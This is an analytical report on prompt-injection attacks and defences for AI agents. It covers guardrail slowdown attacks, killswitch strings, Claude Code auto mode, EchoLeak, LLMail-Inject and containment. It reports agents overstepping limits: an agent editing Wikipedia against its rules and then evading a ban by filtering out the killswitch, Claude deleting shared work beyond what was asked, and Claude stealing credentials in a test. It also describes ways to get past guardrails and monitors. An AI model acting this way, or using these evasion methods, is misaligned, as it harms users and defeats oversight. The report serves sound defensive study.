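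People soon began using the string to keep agents away. Aphyr, a blogger tired of spam written by language models, added it to every page of a blog. In Aphyr's tests, the string had no effect on Claude in some kinds of formatting, and Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of the current one, so the method was less dependable than it first appeared.

In March 2026, Wikipedia editors used the string against an agent called TomWikiAssist, which had been writing articles in breach of the site's rules. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the agent fell silent after an editor posted the string. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the I'm Being Censored Playbook After Getting Banned* also describes the use of this "killswitch". A second attempt some days later failed, apparently because the operator had changed the agent's code.

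In *The Refusal String Attack*, published under the name clawtom, the agent reports that every scheduled run that fetched its Wikipedia talk page failed without an error message, and that finding the cause took twelve hours. The logs showed usage-policy violations, which suggested that the agent was doing something wrong. The operator first removed the agent's Wikipedia task, but the runs kept failing, probably because the string was still in the stored history. The eventual fix was to replace the string before it reached the model and to clear the history. An AI agent's account of events may be unreliable, but this fix is consistent with the failure of the second attempt on Wikipedia.

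By May 2026, Anthropic had changed Claude so that the string no longer worked, according to Frichette. Anthropic could do this because the string was only for testing. The maker of an injection detector can't use the same fix, because a detector has to flag obvious injections.

The episode also shows that people who stop agents aren't necessarily criminals. Wikipedia's editors were enforcing their rules, and Aphyr wanted less spam. Website owners with similar complaints may far outnumber people who want to steal through an agent, and stopping an agent takes much less skill than stealing through it.

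### Slow verdicts

A slow judge can also stop an agent if the program waits for a verdict before each action. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text that made guardrails write far longer analyses than usual. Most of these guardrails were judges that list possible risks, weigh the evidence and then give a verdict. The planted text resembled further parts of that analysis, so the guardrails treated it as more work to do.

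Earlier slowdown attacks planted puzzles or other unrelated tasks. When Zhou and colleagues tried six of them on a guardrail, its analysis grew by at most 20%, because a guardrail mostly inspects a puzzle instead of trying to solve it. Their own attack text made the analysis 13 to 63 times longer across eight models. They developed it on one open model, so the attacker didn't need access to the target guardrail.

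The largest delay occurred in a system where several agents pass messages to each other. One check took 731 seconds instead of about five, or 148 times as long. The average delay was about ten times normal for text planted in a tool output and eight times normal for text planted in a message between agents.

Planted text can delay agents that never read it if they share a guardrail with an agent that does. In one set-up, a supervisor gave work to four agents, and a single guardrail ran their checks one at a time. When one agent's check ran for more than twelve minutes, the others waited between 113 and 146 seconds, and the system's throughput fell by 23.3%.

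Text that an attacker plants in a coding project stays there until someone removes it, so it could slow every agent that reads it, including those of other developers. Zhou and colleagues estimate that one poisoned documentation file could increase the time spent on checks from 138 seconds to 59 minutes per task. They seem to have calculated this by multiplying the normal time by the average growth in reasoning tokens, not by measuring the delay.

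Zhou and colleagues' test on desktop agents is less convincing. The guardrail they tested, ShieldAgent, normally gives a short answer and stops. They got it to run for 179 seconds instead of 12 only by forcing it to keep writing past that point, which an attacker who can only plant text could not do. If anything, the result suggests that short answers protect a guardrail from this attack.

A classifier is even less exposed, because it outputs only a score and writes no analysis that an attacker could lengthen. The judges in Liu's comparison would have the same advantage, because they answered only yes or no, but they may miss attacks that a judge would catch by writing out its reasoning.

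### When no verdict arrives

A program can limit how long it waits for a slow verdict, but it then needs a rule for when time runs out. It can let the action proceed (fail open) or block it (fail closed). Zhou and colleagues compared the two rules on ten shopping tasks, using a web agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini. They put the text that slows the detector in the shop's pages, hidden from human visitors.

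| Condition | Tasks completed | Average time per step | Average tokens per task | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.3 seconds | 793 | 0 |
| Attack, no time limit | 4 of 10 | 35.3 seconds | 31,203 | 5 |
| Attack, 30-second limit, then allow | 6 of 10 | 22.3 seconds | 2,409 | 17 |
| Attack, 30-second limit, then block | 3 of 10 | 57.5 seconds | 5,644 | 34 |

The fail-closed program blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions. The fail-open program let the agent keep working, and the agent completed one more task than it had without an attack. Zhou and colleagues explain that the guardrail sometimes blocks harmless actions by mistake, which it can't do when an action goes ahead after a timeout.

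The number of blocked actions is the clearest result. With only ten tasks, differences of one or two tasks could easily be chance. The averages also depend heavily on one checkout task, which used 168,045 tokens, more than half the total for the condition without a time limit. The average of 57.5 seconds per step is too long for single checks with a 30-second limit, so it probably includes retries or other delays.

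The fail-open program completed more tasks but was not the safer choice, because it let actions through without review. On the checkout task, ten of the agent's eleven steps timed out, and the agent submitted a payment that the guardrail had not reviewed. The user wanted this payment, but the program would also have let through a transfer to a thief. In the multi-agent test, a guardrail that used up its token budget let through malicious content that it would normally have blocked. An attacker can therefore use a slowdown to get an injection past a fail-open guardrail.

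Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins under either rule. That is true of a single rule for every action, but a program can apply different rules to different actions. Let q be the probability that an action is harmful given that its check timed out, H the cost of allowing a harmful action and V the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when

q·H > (1 − q)·V.

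Suppose blocking a harmless action costs the user $5 in lost time. If a harmful payment would cost $1,000, the program should block the payment after a timeout whenever q is above about 0.5%. If a harmful product search would cost only $1, the program should block the search only when q is above about 83%. A shopping agent could therefore fail open for searches and fail closed for payments.

A timeout is also evidence of an attack. The guardrail never timed out on the clean site, so 34 timeouts in one set of tasks should make an operator suspicious. The timeouts raise q, which strengthens the case for blocking risky actions. With those actions blocked, the attacker can still prevent the purchase but can't use the delay to steal.

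### Limiting the damage

If a program drops the flagged text and continues, the agent can still complete any task that doesn't depend on that text. In the AgentSentry experiment, removing only the suspect passage let the agent complete most of the tasks it would have failed if the run had ended.

How much an attacker can make the agent lose depends on how much text the program drops when the detector flags an injection. If a tool returns twenty emails as one output, a stranger who sends one obvious injection can make the agent lose all twenty. Screening each email separately limits the loss to the stranger's email. An attacker who controls the only copy of something the agent needs, such as a seller's product page, can still stop the task. But that attacker could usually stop it anyway by deleting the page, so the detector adds little to the danger.

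Clearing the agent's history ends the repeated halts that planted text causes while it remains in the prompt. The halts resume if the agent fetches the same page again, which is why TomWikiAssist's operator also had to filter the text. Clearing the whole history also erases the record of what the agent has done, so the agent might repeat a payment. Removing only the turn that contains the planted text avoids most of this problem.

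A time limit on each check reduces token use but still allows a long total delay. In the shopping test, a 30-second limit cut average token use per task by 92% when the program failed open and by 82% when it failed closed. With that limit, a task with 15 actions could spend seven and a half minutes on checks, compared with about 19 seconds at normal speed. A five-second limit would reduce the worst case to 75 seconds but would cut off legitimate checks that need longer.

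If the guardrail has a time limit for the whole task, an attacker can make it use up that time on unimportant early steps, leaving none to check a later payment. Reserving some of the time for risky actions would prevent this.

Putting a classifier in front of the judge didn't stop the attack in tests by Zhou and colleagues. Protect AI's classifier gave their planted text an injection score below 0.001, although it gave classic injections a score of 1. They also argue that a more capable judge would write longer analyses because it follows the planted structure more faithfully, but their results are mixed. In the web test, the same planted text slowed GPT-4o-mini by a factor of 27.6 but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by only 6.9.

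**Separate capacity.** Operating systems limit how much memory and processor time one program can take from the others. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) compares attacks that drain an agent's tokens to denial of service on a computer without such limits, and notes that the victim also has to pay for the tokens. Giving each agent its own share of the guardrail's capacity would keep the other agents from having to wait behind the one that reads the planted text, but it would not help that agent. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this remedy. Fully separate guardrails would leave expensive hardware idle much of the time, so limiting how much of a shared guardrail one agent can use at once may be more practical.

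An agent that might stop work because of a false warning can first check the warning against records that the attacker can't edit. Xiao told agents to do this and labelled each record with how far they could trust its source. Gemini 3 Flash then completed all 15 document tasks with false warnings, up from 13% with the cautious prompt, and GPT-5.4 completed 73%, up from 33%. Forged labels made little difference on these tasks because the agents could still check the official records.

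The method was less successful on 16 publishing tasks, where GPT-5.4's completion rate rose only from 31% to 38%. Agents still disclosed confidential data in some of these tests, so an agent that disregards false warnings doesn't necessarily heed real ones. Xiao supplied the trust labels, but a company would need a reliable way to produce them before using the method.

Alerts can shorten an outage, but they can't prevent the agent from being stopped. Frichette recommends alerting operators to sudden rises in refusals and isolating sessions that keep refusing. The alert should also identify the tool output that caused the stop, as TomWikiAssist's twelve hours of failures show. An operator could then see that one web page had stopped the agent for many users, although a single email that stopped one person's agent would not stand out.

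Slowdowns are harder to notice than halts. *OTora* (2026), which studies attacks that prolong an agent's own reasoning, points out that a slowdown can stay within the normal range for difficult tasks. Strict limits on unusual activity would then flag legitimate work, while loose limits would let the attack continue.

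## Detectors in deployed products, and as one layer among several

Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code screens tool outputs for prompt injection but keeps working when it flags one, so an attacker can't stop it just by planting an obvious injection. The screening is part of auto mode, in which a model also approves or blocks the agent's actions, replacing most requests for the user's approval. Claude Code originally asked before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and over time many stopped paying close attention to them.

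### How auto mode works

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix a bug, and the agent opens a web page containing a planted instruction to upload the project's passwords.

1. A detector, which Anthropic calls a probe, scans the page before it enters the agent's prompt.
2. If the page looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the program adds a warning to the prompt. The warning tells the agent to treat the page as suspect and keep to the user's request. The agent still receives the whole page.
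3. If the agent proposes the upload anyway, a separate model checks the command before it runs. This action classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but no tool outputs and none of the agent's explanations.
4. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it objects, it considers the action again with written reasoning, and that answer decides.

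The action classifier doesn't read the page, so text on the page can't influence it directly. It doesn't need the page to catch this upload, because sending passwords to an unfamiliar address doesn't fit a request to fix a bug. The classifier also doesn't see the agent's explanations, so a hijacked agent can't use them to justify the upload.

This design prevents the classifier from checking where a value came from. If the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for resistance to injections. The rule about outside text also has an exception. Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 lists CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for a project, among the classifier's inputs, so an attacker who could edit that file might still influence the verdict.

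Anthropic tested the action classifier on three sets of actions. In the "overeager" actions, Claude went beyond what the user had authorised, for example by deleting shared work after a vague request to tidy up.

| Check | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
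| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Reasoning removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through. The 17% figure comes from about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

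Anthropic's account gives no detection rate or false-positive rate for the probe, so the part of auto mode that most resembles the detectors in Liu's comparison has the least published evidence.

An independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a much higher miss rate for the action classifier, partly because auto mode lets the agent edit files in the project folder without a check. The test used deliberately ambiguous tasks, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

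### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the program returns the refusal to the agent as a tool output, along with an instruction to look for a safer way. In a run with 200 checked actions, a 0.4% false-positive rate gives a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, but each one usually leads to a single retry rather than ending the run.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user. An unattended run has nobody to ask, so Claude Code originally ended it at that point. According to the November documentation, the agent instead skips the blocked action and keeps working. An attacker can therefore no longer end an unattended run by provoking repeated blocks, but a hijacked agent gets more chances to find a harmful action that the classifier allows.

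Auto mode fails closed when the classifier gives no verdict. When Anthropic's servers do the checking, ten responses in a row without a verdict can stop the agent's current turn. An attacker who could make the checks time out might still halt the agent, as in the tests by Zhou and colleagues.

### Tests against people and against attackers

Auto mode mainly replaces a person clicking "approve", so Anthropic compared the two. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one approval request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less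 careful than usual. Still, the decline supports the earlier worry that people who approve many harmless actions stop reading them.

For injections, Anthropic commissioned an evaluation from a company called Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each.

| Agent | Attack success without the guard | Attack success with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) | 0.09% on average | 0% |
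| OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is impressive for Claude Code as a whole but is weak evidence about auto mode. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The Codex results are more informative about guards, since OpenAI's comparable setting, Auto-review, cut successful attacks from 137 to 42. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the current figure may differ.

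Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't revise them to beat auto mode. Ten runs of one scenario also test only one attack. Even with no successes in 72 scenarios, attacks could still succeed in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

Later in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, security researcher Johann Rehberger tried three variants of an attack on Claude Code in auto mode, five times each, and got it to run an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of attempts. Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed and, in his paraphrase, called it a convenience feature that relies on "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee".

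The two results are compatible. Five runs per variant are too few for a precise success rate, but enough to show that the attack works. Rehberger also designed it for this product, while the commissioned test reused attacks built for something else. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, had welcomed the zero result but wanted more independent confirmation. He later added a reader's point that Rehberger's attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed malicious instructions from the website. A perfect injection detector might therefore have missed it.

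Auto mode also raised harmful false alarms in Rehberger's runs. A few times, Claude detected the compromise and tried to stop the attacker's program, but auto mode blocked the command.

Another test suggests that the action classifier works better with more context. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier extra information, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the revised classifier caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in normal use.

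### EchoLeak and the makers' positions

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files, had several layers of protection in early 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw that let an outsider bypass all of them and steal internal data by sending an employee one email. The employee didn't have to click anything.

Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email because it read like an ordinary request to the person receiving it. The next safeguards were supposed to stop Copilot's answers from sending data to outside websites, but they also had gaps. The security company Aim Labs built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw in May. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

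The later safeguards were ordinary code, so persuasive wording made no difference to them. They failed because their rules didn't cover every route by which data could leave. Aim Labs could look for a gap in each layer separately and then combine them. A low chance that a random attack passes every layer therefore gives little assurance against a skilled attacker with time to test.

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Microsoft classes its injection classifier, Prompt Shields, as probabilistic. It prefers deterministic defences where possible and tries to design products so that a successful injection does no harm. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve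 and send it. Microsoft's guidance for developers also recommends planning for some attacks to succeed.

OpenAI takes a similar position, and wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). In March 2026, it compared an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will mislead the worker, so the employer's software limits how much the worker can give away. In the marketplace example, such a limit would prevent a huge refund but might well allow an extra $175.

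OpenAI applies the same idea to data leaks. A check called Safe Url looks for when ChatGPT is about to send a third party information from the conversation. ChatGPT then either asks the user to confirm the transfer, or blocks it and has the agent try another way. The check is based on where the information is going, so it can work even when nobody has recognised the injection that caused the transfer.

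### Whether two layers miss the same attacks

The case for layering starts with a simple calculation. If two detectors each miss 10% of injections and their misses are independent, together they miss

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01,

or 1%. Without independence, the correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

The last factor can be far above 10%. Suppose each detector misses 10% of injections, including a shared 5% that both always miss because they read so much like ordinary text. If the detectors miss the others independently, together they would miss about 5.3% of injections, more than five times the simple prediction. An attacker can raise that rate by sending only injections of the kind that both detectors miss.

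The competition described in *LLMail-Inject* provides data to test the calculation. Its 839 participants wrote emails meant to make an assistant send a message its user hadn't requested. They knew which defences they faced and submitted 208,095 distinct attacks. Afterwards, the organisers ran their detectors on 25,323 first-round submissions that had made the assistant call its email tool.

The text classifier, a Microsoft product, missed 39.6% of these, and a judge missed 0.6%. A third detector, TaskTracker, compares a language model's internal activations before and after the model reads the emails. It missed 23.9% when built on Phi-3 and 11.9% when built on Phi-4. The next table compares the misses expected if the detectors' errors were independent with those the organisers measured.

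| Combination | Missed, if independent | Missed, measured |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier and TaskTracker (Phi-3) | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Text classifier and TaskTracker (Phi-4) | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Both versions of TaskTracker | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| Text classifier and judge | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| All four | 0.007% | 0.2% |

Every combination of detectors missed more attacks than it would have if the detectors' errors were independent. The gap is larger for the two versions of TaskTracker, which work the same way, than for either version paired with the text classifier. A buyer who wants a second layer should therefore choose one that uses different information from the first. All four detectors together missed about 30 times the share of attacks that independent errors would produce, but only a third as many as the judge missed alone.

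People and auto mode also miss the same dangerous commands slightly more often than chance would explain. In Anthropic's study, both the tester and auto mode let the dangerous command through in 110 of 1,053 sessions, compared with about 100 expected if their misses were independent.

The competition also provides a better argument for layers than the multiplication does. About 19% of the first-round emails that the detectors caught had made the assistant call the email tool, compared with 4% of those that got past the detectors. Here again, evading the detector and persuading the agent put conflicting demands on the attacker.

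Combining defences helped against participants who were trying to beat them all. At one level, where participants had to steal a figure from another email, 60% of the teams that tried beat the text classifier and 32% beat the judge, but only 17% beat all the defences together. In a second round with improved defences, no team beat the full set protecting GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had changed several defences at once, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

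False alarms also add up across layers. If either detector can block an output and each has a 1% false-positive rate, the combined rate can be as high as 2%. Auto mode mostly avoids this problem because the probe only adds a warning.

Two quite different layers can still miss the same attack. Suppose an agent built like auto mode had to settle the refund dispute in the marketplace example. The buyer's false total of $1,074.99 contains no command, so the probe would probably not flag it. The agent would propose a refund, as the user asked. The action classifier would not receive the order record that authorises only $899.99, because the program withholds all tool outputs from it. This protects the classifier from planted instructions but also removes the evidence that the amount is wrong.

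### Isolation and containment

Some defences don't depend on recognising an injection. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses two models to isolate untrusted text. One reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other extracts values from untrusted text but can't call tools. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each value came from and applies security rules before each tool call.

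For the bill in the first example, the plan would be to read the file, extract the amount and the account number, and make one payment. A planted passage couldn't add a second transfer, because the planning model never reads the file. The passage could still supply a false account number, so the system would also need a rule, such as one that allows payments only to accounts the user has approved. Microsoft's FIDES also uses information-flow control, which tracks how data moves through a program, to give a deterministic guarantee.

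Isolation can prevent an agent from doing useful work. A planner that never reads tool outputs can't add a step that an output calls for, such as the account verification in *AgentDyn*. A developer could let the planner read some tool outputs, but would lose part of isolation's security guarantee.

Containment limits what the agent can reach without changing how it reasons, for instance by running it in a sandbox that has no access to the network or stored passwords.

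| Approach | What it guarantees | Cost to ordinary work | Effort to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Nothing about a new attack | False alarms and some delay | An extra check on each tool output |
| Isolation | Planted text can't add steps to the plan, and values have to obey the rules | The agent can't follow useful instructions that it finds while working | A redesigned agent |
| Containment | The agent can't reach anything outside the boundary, provided the boundary has no gaps | The agent can't do work that needs outside access | Set-up and maintenance as the agent gets new abilities |

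In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explained why the company wants containment as well as model-based defences. In a public prompt-injection test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. An agent that reads outside text all day may face many attempts, so a low success rate per attempt is not enough.

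Anthropic also describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it to steal the employee's cloud credentials. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. A detector that screens tool outputs would not have examined the instructions, because they came from the user, and Claude's action matched what the user had typed. Blocking the network connection or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would have stopped the theft.

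Containment can make an agent more convenient as well as safer. After Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, approval requests fell by 84%, because the agent could work freely inside the sandbox. But stricter containment has drawbacks. Claude Cowork ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's own, so companies' security software couldn't monitor the agent. Cowork also didn't work when the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the part that handles the conversation with the user outside it.

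The boundary itself can have gaps. Cowork needed access to Anthropic's own servers, and an outside researcher found that a malicious file could get Claude to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account there. The network filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's servers were on its list of permitted sites. Anthropic fixed this by rejecting requests that used credentials other than the user's. It concluded that permitting a site gives an attacker access to everything the agent can do through that site, and that custom-built security components are often the weakest.

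Anthropic prefers containment but still inspects tool outputs before the agent reads them, although this adds delay and misses some attacks. Reviewing the log later would not reveal an injection that persuaded an agent to leak data through a permitted channel, because the log would contain only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic says a small, fast model can do the screening. It also expects injections saved in an agent's long-term memory to become a bigger problem, because the agent reloads them at the start of every session. It says more products will need to screen that memory.
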